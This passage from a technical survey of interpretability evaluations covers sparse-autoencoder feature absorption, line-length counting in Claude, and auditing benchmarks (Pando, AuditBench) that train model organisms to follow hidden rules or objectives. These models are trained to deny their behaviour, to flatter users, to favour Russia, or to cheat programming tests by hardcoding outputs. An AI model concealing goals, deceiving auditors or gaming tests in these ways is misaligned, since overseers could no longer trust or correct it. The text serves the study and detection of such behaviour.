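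No autoencoder matched the probes. As usual, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. On average, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but no single L0 was best for every letter. F1 for the rare letter Z was highest at the lowest L0 available.

Low recall can be a harmless result of feature splitting, where an autoencoder divides one feature among several latents. In one autoencoder, the letter L had two latents, one for tokens beginning with a lowercase l and one for tokens beginning with a capital. Using both improved F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent improved it by less than 0.01, so the two together capture the whole feature.

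The token "short" is a worse case, because the S-word detector, latent 6510, does not activate on it and latent 1085 provides the S information instead. Both latents belong to a layer-3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59. Before switching off latents, Chanin and colleagues inserted this autoencoder into the model and added its reconstruction error back, so that the insertion alone changed nothing. Switching off latent 1085 cut the model's margin for the letter S by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect smaller than 0.5.

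Examples of latent 1085 would repeatedly show the word "short" without revealing that the latent is also used for spelling. Examples of latent 6510 wouldn't reveal a problem either, because they show only where the latent fires, not where it should have fired but didn't.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the true first letter and turning on the latent for another. In layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since turning off a latent that is already off has no effect. But the experiment doesn't establish that the unchanged tokens were the absorbed ones.

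### Why merging lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues showed the cause in a toy example with four features. The features' directions were at right angles to each other, and each feature had a strength of 1 whenever it fired. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. The autoencoder had four latents, enough for one per feature. When the features fired independently, it recovered all four perfectly.

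In the next test, feature 1 still fired on 5% of inputs, but only when feature 0 also fired. The autoencoder's latent for feature 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and its latent for feature 1 now pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The autoencoder still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be the direction of the parent ("starts with S") and c the direction of the child ("short"), both of length 1 and at right angles. The child never fires alone, so whenever it is present, the activation is p + c. As with two Othello squares whose discs appear together, two separate latents need a total strength of 2 to reconstruct this sum, and one merged latent needs only √2. The penalty on total strength therefore favours merging, which saves 0.59 each time the child fires. At a child rate of 5%, the average saving is

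0.05 × (2 − √2) ≈ 0.03 per input

The parent fires alone on the other 20% of inputs, adding 1 to the pair's total each time. So the pair's average total drops by about a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.27.

A simple encoder can do this. The parent latent's encoder direction is p − c, which gives 1 when the parent is present alone and 0 when the child is also present. The child latent's encoder direction is c, but its decoder direction is p + c. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions could help detect absorption.

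Training doesn't have to jump from one solution to the other. If the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, the total strength is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls all the way from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. (The proof by Chanin and colleagues lets the merged direction grow longer than 1, so the total there falls from 2 to 1. Either way, absorption pays.) It follows that longer training is no remedy, because the absorbed solution has the lower loss.

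Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, the merged latent could not adjust parent and child separately, so the parent's latent still fired as a correction. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, it did not fire. Absorption can also occur in designs without a penalty on strength. In a BatchTopK autoencoder, merging two latents frees a place for another latent to fire, and one such autoencoder absorbed the parent in a similar toy example.

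### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues defined, for each letter,

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens of that letter that the probe classifies correctly

A token counts as absorbed if the probe identifies the letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter are inactive (including any split latents), and one other latent clearly takes their place. That latent must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and switching it off must lower the model's score by at least 1.0 more than switching off any other latent. Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including some trained for the study on small Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders.

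Chanin and colleagues set these thresholds by looking at examples, and they report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0. The similarity threshold is weak, since about one random direction in nine would pass it in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The measure therefore depends mostly on the switching-off test, which stops being useful after layer 17 because attention has by then copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, and changing the original token no longer affects the answer. The rate also misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents, so Chanin and colleagues regard it as an underestimate.

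Its reliance on the probe is harder to fix. The probe determines both which tokens count and which direction means "starts with S", so the answer key comes partly from another interpretability method.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for autoencoders, replaced the switching-off test with a comparison of contributions along the probe's direction. A latent's contribution is its strength times the similarity between its direction and the probe's. For each token, M is the contribution of the main latents, A is the contribution of the others that point the probe's way, and

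absorption score = A / (A + M)

The score is 0 if the main latents account for all of the model's activation in that direction. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which applies the test to language models with some weights removed, gives an example in which the main latent fires on seven of ten S-words and other latents make up for the missing three, for a score of 30%.

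This version works at every layer and detects partial absorption. In the toy example where the parent's latent fired at 0.22, the merged latent supplied the other 0.78, so the score is 0.78. The original rate would not count that input as absorption.

The new score no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing latent, and it includes some noise. The settings listed for SAEBench set no minimum similarity and no limit on how many latents can count as absorbing. Suppose a healthy "starts with S" latent, with a similarity of 0.6 to the probe, fires alongside 80 unrelated latents of equal strength. By chance, about 40 of these will have a slight positive similarity to the probe, and in 2,304 dimensions their contributions add up to about 0.66. The token could then score about 0.5 with no absorption. This noise would make scores worse as L0 rises, but they improve, so it probably doesn't drive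 the large differences between designs, though small differences are less reliable.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) partly addressed the worry about the probe in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* by counting absorption without one. They called a token absorbed if none of the letter's main latents fired on it but a latent for some subset of the letter's tokens did. Across their TopK autoencoders, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with a probe-based count, and 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without the probe. Using a probe therefore seems to do little harm in comparisons between autoencoders.

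### Ranking new designs

Since a program can score any autoencoder on first letters, this has become a routine test for new designs. In SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption, and larger dictionaries barely affected them, while absorption in the other designs got worse. This fits how Matryoshka autoencoders are trained. Their early latents must also work without the later ones, so a general latent among them has to fire on "short" even if a later, more specific latent does too.

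*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning parents to latents during training and letting a child fire only if its parent fires. A child therefore cannot fire in place of its own parent, though a latent elsewhere in the tree still could. On GPT-2 small, Tree and Matryoshka autoencoders did about equally well on absorption and better than TopK, while Matching Pursuit did worse than TopK. Matryoshka also beat Matching Pursuit on the artificial features of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

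GPT-2 small may be a poor model for this test, though. SAEBench found that absorption results on Pythia-160M, which is similar in size, differed substantially from those on Gemma-2-2B, and it attributes the difference to small models having weaker representations of things like spelling. If a model hardly encodes a token's first letter, an autoencoder can't be expected to have a clean latent for it.

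Few tests of absorption go beyond spelling. *HiPACE* (2026) preregistered one such test of its theory of absorption, using 50 families of related concepts. The test measured how often the same latent was the strongest for different members of a family, and the theory's predictions failed. But in a family of K members, any one latent has a 1/K chance of being the strongest, so the score depends on the size of the family. The paper leaves open whether the predictions failed because of a flaw in the theory or in the score.

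### Missed tokens that no latent absorbed

A latent can miss a token for reasons other than absorption. Zhang and colleagues ran the first-letter test on 36 autoencoders for a Gemma model. TopK autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40 absorbed 22 to 32% of tokens, while TopK autoencoders of any width with an L0 of 160 or more absorbed at most 2.4%. Standard ReLU autoencoders absorbed at most 7.8%.

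Those low ReLU figures are partly misleading. When L0 was below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent covered the rest. These autoencoders had no latent for the letter. A design could get an excellent absorption score by failing to represent the feature, so the score needs to be read alongside recall.

Zhang and colleagues then examined what the letter latents detect by taking, for each letter and autoencoder, the narrowest latent that covered the letter. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching "starts with this letter". In 55% of cases, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens overall. The extra tokens tended to have the letter near the start. For instance, the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

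Many of the tokens these latents missed were not English. The latent for B missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and no other latent had absorbed them. The probe did badly on such tokens too, which suggests that the model itself encodes their first letter only weakly.

In Othello, the labels "black" and "white" didn't match how the model represents the board. Spelling has a milder version of this problem. If the model's own category is closer to "has a B near the start", a latent that tracks that category accurately will lose precision on the first-letter test. Zhang and colleagues' results don't settle whether the broader category is in the model or only in the autoencoders, since the linear probes identify first letters well.

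### Counting characters in a line

Besides yes-or-no properties, such as whether a token starts with a given letter, text has numerical properties that can be checked, such as how many characters a line contains so far. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this number to determine where to break a line in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by Anthropic in October 2025.

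The test text is ordinary prose with its original line breaks removed and new ones inserted at a fixed maximum width, from 15 to 150 characters. Claude adapts to the width by the third line. In one example, the width is 50 and the current line ends in "also called" after 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which won't fit, so Claude predicts a line break. If the sentence is about tin instead, Claude continues on the same line. To get this right from token numbers alone, the model has to add up token lengths, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out the length of the next word.

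A linear probe predicts the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve in about six dimensions rather than along a single direction. A weighted sum of six coordinates can track progress along such a curve very well, so the probe does recover the count, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the model stores the count along a straight line or a curve.

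The curve serves a purpose. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them, and if the count i and the line width k were each stored along one direction, the result would be proportional to i × k. That just grows with both numbers and doesn't signal when they are close. On a circle, with an angle θ for each character, the result is

cos(θ(i − k))

which is largest when i equals k. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the count so that the match is best slightly before the line is full. One such head cannot tell 5 remaining characters from 17, and several with different offsets together can.

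Their interventions support this account. Deleting the six dimensions in an early layer did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing only the values in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether Claude broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues' account of the mechanism also led them to a prediction about unfamiliar input. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in lists of code changes they also attend to the marker "@@". So they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to the marker, and Claude stopped favouring a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects, and those with strong effects mostly came from code. This is better evidence for their account than another probe score, because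 they would have been unlikely to identify that marker from a wrong account.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching alone and made no progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Without labels, it found ten features for the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at a time. The researchers still needed the known answer to interpret these features, which looked like a confusing set of detectors for wrapped text until plotted against the true counts.

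These ten features are hard to score against the known answer. None of them detects "42 characters" well, so they would do poorly on a measure like the coverage score in the board-game tests, but together they reconstruct the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues call the description true but needlessly complicated, and use the term "complexity tax" for the complexity added by representing one curve as many pieces.

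Limiting how many latents may fire together can force a sparse autoencoder to use many latents for one feature. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that if fewer latents may fire together than a feature has dimensions, the number of latents needed grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks. To represent a circle with an error of at most 10% of the radius, an autoencoder needs 32 latents if only one may fire at a time. If two may fire together, four are enough, one for each direction along two axes.

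Even then, adding latents can lower the penalty on total strength. For a point halfway between two axes, the penalty is 1.41 with the axis latents and 1 with a latent of its own. The same reduction drives absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative lets each unit of the dictionary span several dimensions. It showed less first-letter absorption than ordinary autoencoders on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but it reconstructed activations less well in the matched comparisons on GPT-2.

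The shape of the curve may also vary between models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studied character counts in another model, where deleting the directions of a fitted helix did little harm on narrow lines but raised the line-breaking error as lines got wider. Fine-tuning the model to match an ideal helix left an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced straight line. Fine-tuning it directly on line-breaking gave the lowest error, 4.6. Yet the helix explained only 19% of the variance in that best model's activations over the full range of counts, barely more than the 18% before fine-tuning, so a method that found no clear helix there would have missed little.

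## Language models fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule

It is hard to check whether a language model quietly favours one country in policy discussions, or tailors its answers to get high ratings. To test interpretability methods on questions like these, researchers have to create the answer themselves. They fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, until it follows a rule or goal they chose. An investigator who doesn't know the rule then tries to find it. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

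An earlier version of this test used image classifiers. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans" in one classifier, each linking a trigger to a wrong answer. A smiley emoji pasted into any picture made the classifier answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time. A fork appearing naturally in a picture made it answer "cicada", but only 31% of the time. When they gave 16 saliency methods pictures containing a pasted trigger, most struggled to locate it better than an edge detector would. Seven methods that build images to provoke a chosen answer did better. These methods also work without any picture of the trigger. This matters because someone who already has such pictures can see the classifier get them wrong.

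### A hidden rule for buying cars

Language models pose an extra problem because an investigator can ask them what they are doing. If asking is enough to find the hidden rule, an interpretability tool may seem to work while adding nothing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to control for this.

Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions. In one of three scenarios, the model reads ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it. Five of the facts have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, and new or used) and five are numbers (year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price). Each copy follows its own random decision tree, which uses one to four of these fields and doesn't have to make sense. For example, a two-field rule might be to buy a used car if it costs less than $50,000 and a new one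 if it costs more.

Each copy trained on 100,000 examples with about 1,000 different wordings. Zhong and colleagues kept only those that followed their rule at least 95% of the time in a wording they had not seen. They also trained the copies to explain themselves in one of three ways:

- Faithful copies give the true reason, such as "yes, because the condition is used and the price is below $50,000".
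- Misleading copies make the same decisions but explain them with a different rule, which uses none of the true fields.
- The remaining copies learn only to answer yes or no.

The investigator gets a copy's decisions on ten random cars and, in most versions of the test, one tool's output for the same cars. One language model, GPT-5.1, uses this information to propose a rule. Another, GPT-4.1, applies the rule to 90 other cars, and the score is the share of the copy's decisions on those cars that it predicts correctly.

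### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool could help. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new car and Y the model's decision about it. For the best possible investigator,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √( I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2 )

The quantity I is the information that W provides about the decision beyond what D, V and X provide. If the model's explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero, and looking inside the model cannot improve the predictions.

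The bound is much less informative when I is above zero. A gain of 5 percentage points requires an I of only 0.005, in units where a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers carries 0.69. Under the bound, a tool that adds very little new information could therefore raise accuracy noticeably. The bound also assumes that the investigator makes perfect use of the information it has. A real investigator might benefit from a tool that only restates more clearly what the ten decisions already imply.

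### Which tools helped

The table gives average accuracy over all three scenarios, in percent. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way.

| Method | What the investigator gets besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking | The model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
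| Plain gradients | How strongly a small change to each field would shift the model between yes and no | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | A similar score, from a modified gradient calculation | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | The tokens each layer's activation would produce if it were the last layer | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents | The latents with the most influence on the answer, with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
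| Circuit tracing | A graph of how interpretable units affect one another | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree vote | Nothing, but a program replaces the language models | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when the explanations were faithful. It might have done better if the investigator had not limited the model to ten tokens to finish its sentence, which is barely enough to name two fields. When the explanations were misleading, asking was slightly worse than using the decisions alone, and the proposed rules named the decoy fields more often than expected by chance.

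The two gradient methods were the only internal tools that helped consistently. They added about 3 to 5 points when there was no faithful explanation. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing did not reliably help, and neither did several other ways of selecting SAE latents.

The last row makes the gains from gradients look smaller. The tree vote samples 200,000 possible decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions and lets the rest vote on each new car. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet with misleading explanations it did about as well as RelP. It has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a small tree, which the investigator isn't told. Even so, the investigator could probably have got some of the benefit of gradients by reasoning better about the same ten cars.

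RelP's lead is clearer in identifying the fields that the rule uses. Without explanations, its F1 score for the fields was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the tree vote and 0.62 for the investigator with decisions only. An investigator that knows the fields can still predict poorly, because it also needs the thresholds. A tree with four fields has 16 end points, so ten cars leave at least six of them unseen. For these trees, every language-model investigator scored between 57% and 61% on the decisions, although RelP's F1 for the fields was 0.57, compared with 0.34 for the investigator with decisions only.

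Tools help most when examples are scarce. When only three decisions were available, RelP's lead over decisions alone grew to about 10 points. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. After 78 attempts, it had improved on RelP's accuracy by only a point or two and had found no new source of information inside the model.

### What the tools were reading

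To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for every field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field was being scored, the field's value, and whether the rule used the field. Only the last helps an investigator find the rule. The analysis covers 80 car-buying models and the five fields with two possible values.

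| Source of the scores | Which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents, most distinctive | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE latents, most influential | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the most distinctive SAE latents mostly show that the model is processing text about cars. On average, the latents' descriptions mentioned the car's condition about 110 times when the rule didn't depend on it and 123 times when it did. They never mentioned colour in either case. But RelP's score for condition rose from 2.5 to 9.0 when the rule depended on it.

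An investigator that sees many latents about a car's condition can't tell whether the model relies on the condition or only represents it. The token "short" illustrated the same distinction for spelling. A gradient comes closer to measuring use, because it estimates how much the answer would change if a latent changed.

The test may be somewhat unfair to the tools that failed. The SAE dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and were trained on Gemma without the planted rules, so they may have no latent for "this field matters". The scores in the analysis also depend on automatically written descriptions, which could be too vague even if the latents were right. And the fine-tuning changed only weights in the attention heads, while circuit tracing breaks down the MLPs. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the fine-tuning data to try to keep the model closer to the original Gemma, but the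 ranking stayed much the same.

### Finding a hidden goal

A Pando investigator knows that there is a rule about ten named fields, whereas someone auditing a real model wouldn't know where to look. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a more open-ended exercise in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. Teams of researchers who had not been told the objective then tried to find it.

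*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active SAE latents was one of the techniques that led teams to the answer. These results are encouraging, but they come from one model and four teams, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

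AI agents can repeat the audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model. A single agent found the full objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

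Anthropic found that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to success. Outside auditors rarely have a model's training data, so this result may not apply to them. Anthropic also developed and tested its agents on the same exercise, which may have inflated the success rates.

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. The milder method trained the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the stricter one also penalized its earlier admissions.

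The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The most useful tools were elaborate forms of prompting. In the best one, a helper model writes many different openings, and the target model continues each as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another, in which the target writes the user's next message, raised the rate to 53.2%. Without the helper, these techniques were no better than chat, partly because the agents hardly used them. The agents never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

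Interpretability tools helped only on the easiest targets. In models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference in models trained on conversations, and after the stricter training they lowered the rate by more than 3 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall. The better tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

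Individual results varied widely. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder found latents for the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. AuditBench therefore measures the tool and the investigator together. A stronger investigator might get more from the same latents and raise the low scores for interpretability.

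Although Pando and AuditBench are designed differently, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little help in both, and prompting did very well when the model could be induced to reveal something. AuditBench did not include the gradient methods that worked in Pando. It is not obvious how one would use them there, because they explain a particular answer, and most of the work in AuditBench is finding a suspicious answer to explain.

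### Does planting leave marks?

The most common objection to all these tests is that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may leave traces in the model that ordinary training would not. A tool could then detect those traces instead of the behaviour, and it would fail on a model that had learned the same behaviour through ordinary training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks in 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They had trained 20 of these themselves and took the rest from earlier research. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and computed the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

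δ_j = average over passages of ( h_j in the fine-tuned model − h_j in the original )

δ was often easy to interpret, although it should have contained nothing recognisable if the fine-tuning had affected only the planted topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, a method that translates vectors into tokens returned words such as "culinary". When the researchers added δ to its activations, the model mentioned cakes in answers on unrelated topics.

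An investigator based on GPT-5 then received this information and could also send five prompts to the models. It identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator without the differences did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The standard for success was fairly low, since recognising that a model had learned about cake baking counted even if the investigator named none of the false facts. By a stricter standard, the scores were 30% and 1%.

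Minder and colleagues think the marks are a form of overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so the model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced each activation's component along δ with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their own training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

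These marks may also explain some of the success of prompting. In AuditBench, one set of models was trained on thousands of documents describing the model's own flaw and given the milder training against confessing it. Prompting these models to continue plain text worked in 87% of runs, but they may simply have been reproducing the training documents. A model that developed the flaw by itself would have no such documents to reproduce.

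### Mixing in other training data

One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts made the marks much fainter. With equal amounts, their investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, some of the models also learned the planted facts less well, which may partly explain why the marks faded.

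Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training until the different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of other data then had no consistent effect on how hard the quirk was to find. It made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Mixing did tend to make the quirks harder to find with the logit lens, which is closer to the tools Minder and colleagues used.

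Other training choices had a larger effect on how hard quirks were to find. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers inserted them into the model's original post-training data instead of adding them afterwards. They also tended to be hard to find in models that had learned them only by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 16% of the time, compared with 41% in models trained directly. The ranking of training methods also changed from quirk to quirk and between the two base models, so a tool's score on one model organism is a poor predictor of its score on another with the same behaviour.

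Planting a behaviour can make a model harder to interpret, so a tool that fails on planted behaviours may still work on natural ones. Zhong and colleagues argue instead that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, and so treat Pando's negative results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 of the Pando models and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation. The models scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that a judge can't tell a model's written reasoning from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them on the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and this did less damage. The logit lens became more useful mainly in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. This correlation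 doesn't show that the logit lens would have beaten the simple baseline in undamaged models, but the damage may partly explain why the logit lens failed in Pando.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, contrary to what Minder and colleagues recommend. In a new set of models with planted medical biases, it made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added conversations. There was nothing to gain in return, since these models had almost no readable marks to begin with. They prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

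W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_fine-tuned

In one model, a q of 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while bringing the model's other abilities closer to the original's.

Even these more careful models give mixed results. Among models with a racial bias, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge, but among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 paper on testing explanations of model behaviour, calls it unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours transfer to natural ones. The evidence so far supports that, and failures on planted behaviours may not transfer either.

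### Knowing the behaviour but not the computation

Even with a perfectly realistic model organism, researchers would know only part of the answer. They know which behaviour they trained and can check that the model shows it, but they do not know how the model produces it.

Zhong and colleagues say they don't claim that their models contain decision trees. A model trained to buy used cars below $50,000 and new cars above that price could check either the condition or the price first and make the same decisions. It could also learn many overlapping rules for particular kinds of car. The buying rule is closely related to XOR, and Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network trained on XOR can match two different algorithms perfectly.

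When circuit tracing fails to help in Pando, the graph may be wrong, or it may be accurate but GPT-5.1 could not turn it into a rule. Pando can't distinguish these cases, because researchers would need to know the circuit as well as the behaviour, as they do for InterpBench's small networks.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, and during the audit it runs under a standing instruction that it is PRISM-4. A model that favours Russia in this role might have acquired something like a preference, or it might be imitating a character it has read about. The answer key lists only "favours Russia", so an investigator who correctly found that the model was playing a character but missed its loyalty to Russia would fail.

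Of the tools tested in Pando, RelP did best but gives the least detailed account of the model's computation. It lists how much each field matters, and that list could be much the same whether the model checks the price or the condition first.

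## Whether results on these tasks carry over to frontier models

The models in these tests are mostly small. Pando's have 2 billion parameters, the toy and compiled networks have far fewer, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama in AuditBench is well behind frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. Anyone who applies a test result to a frontier model has to infer something from it, usually one of these:

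- A method that fails on an easy case will fail on a hard one.
- The method that ranks first on a test will rank first on a large model.
- An error rate measured on a test holds elsewhere.

People often run these together, but they need different premises and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### From failure on an easy case to failure on a hard one

Zhong and colleagues treat the negative results in Pando as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. This inference holds only if the test is easier than the real case in every respect that affects the method, and if the failure comes from the method rather than from how researchers applied or scored it.

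Sparse autoencoders provide the best evidence that results on these tasks carry over to frontier models. Their latents were worse classifiers than probes on artificial data with perfectly linear features, and the autoencoders helped little in Pando or AuditBench. Results on stronger models have been similar. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had expected classifiers built on a few latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but that they mostly didn't. When Anthropic tried to suppress a behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, autoencoders did no better than a direction computed from a single pair of prompts.

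Other failures have turned out to depend on the test. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, measured whether a method can change one fact about an entity and leave the others alone. They used Llama2-7B and five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, a method might have to find the part of the activation for "Paris" that holds the continent. The researchers replace that part with its value from a prompt about Tokyo and compute

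Cause = share of swaps after which the model puts Paris in Asia

Isolation = share of swaps after which the model's other answers about Paris stay the same

score = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

The table gives average scores in percent, for entities and for prompts that the method had not seen in training.

| What the method swaps | How it chooses | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | No choice | 40.5 | 39.5 |
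| Principal components | A classifier for the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | A classifier for the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions learned by DAS | Training on the effects of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions learned by multi-task DAS | The same, with a penalty for changing other facts | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that changed nothing would score about 50, so the autoencoder did slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

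Autoencoders have done much better on later versions of the test. The SAEBench version trains a mask on the swaps themselves to choose which latents to transfer. In a similar editing test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.72. The model and the autoencoder design also differ from those in the earlier test, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. But the selection rule probably contributed, because a classifier picks out latents that correlate with the continent, which may not be the ones that change it.

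A low score may also be partly due to the model. Huang and colleagues found that country was hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude, with all five of their supervised methods. If Llama doesn't store two facts separately, no faithful method can separate them.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, dealt with this problem by first working out what a good dictionary could achieve. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the task in which "Bob" completes a sentence about Ann and Bob. Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that completes it, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The researchers computed a direction for every value of every attribute by averaging, for example

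u(answer = Bob) = average activation when the answer is Bob − average activation overall

and approximated each activation as

a ≈ average activation + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

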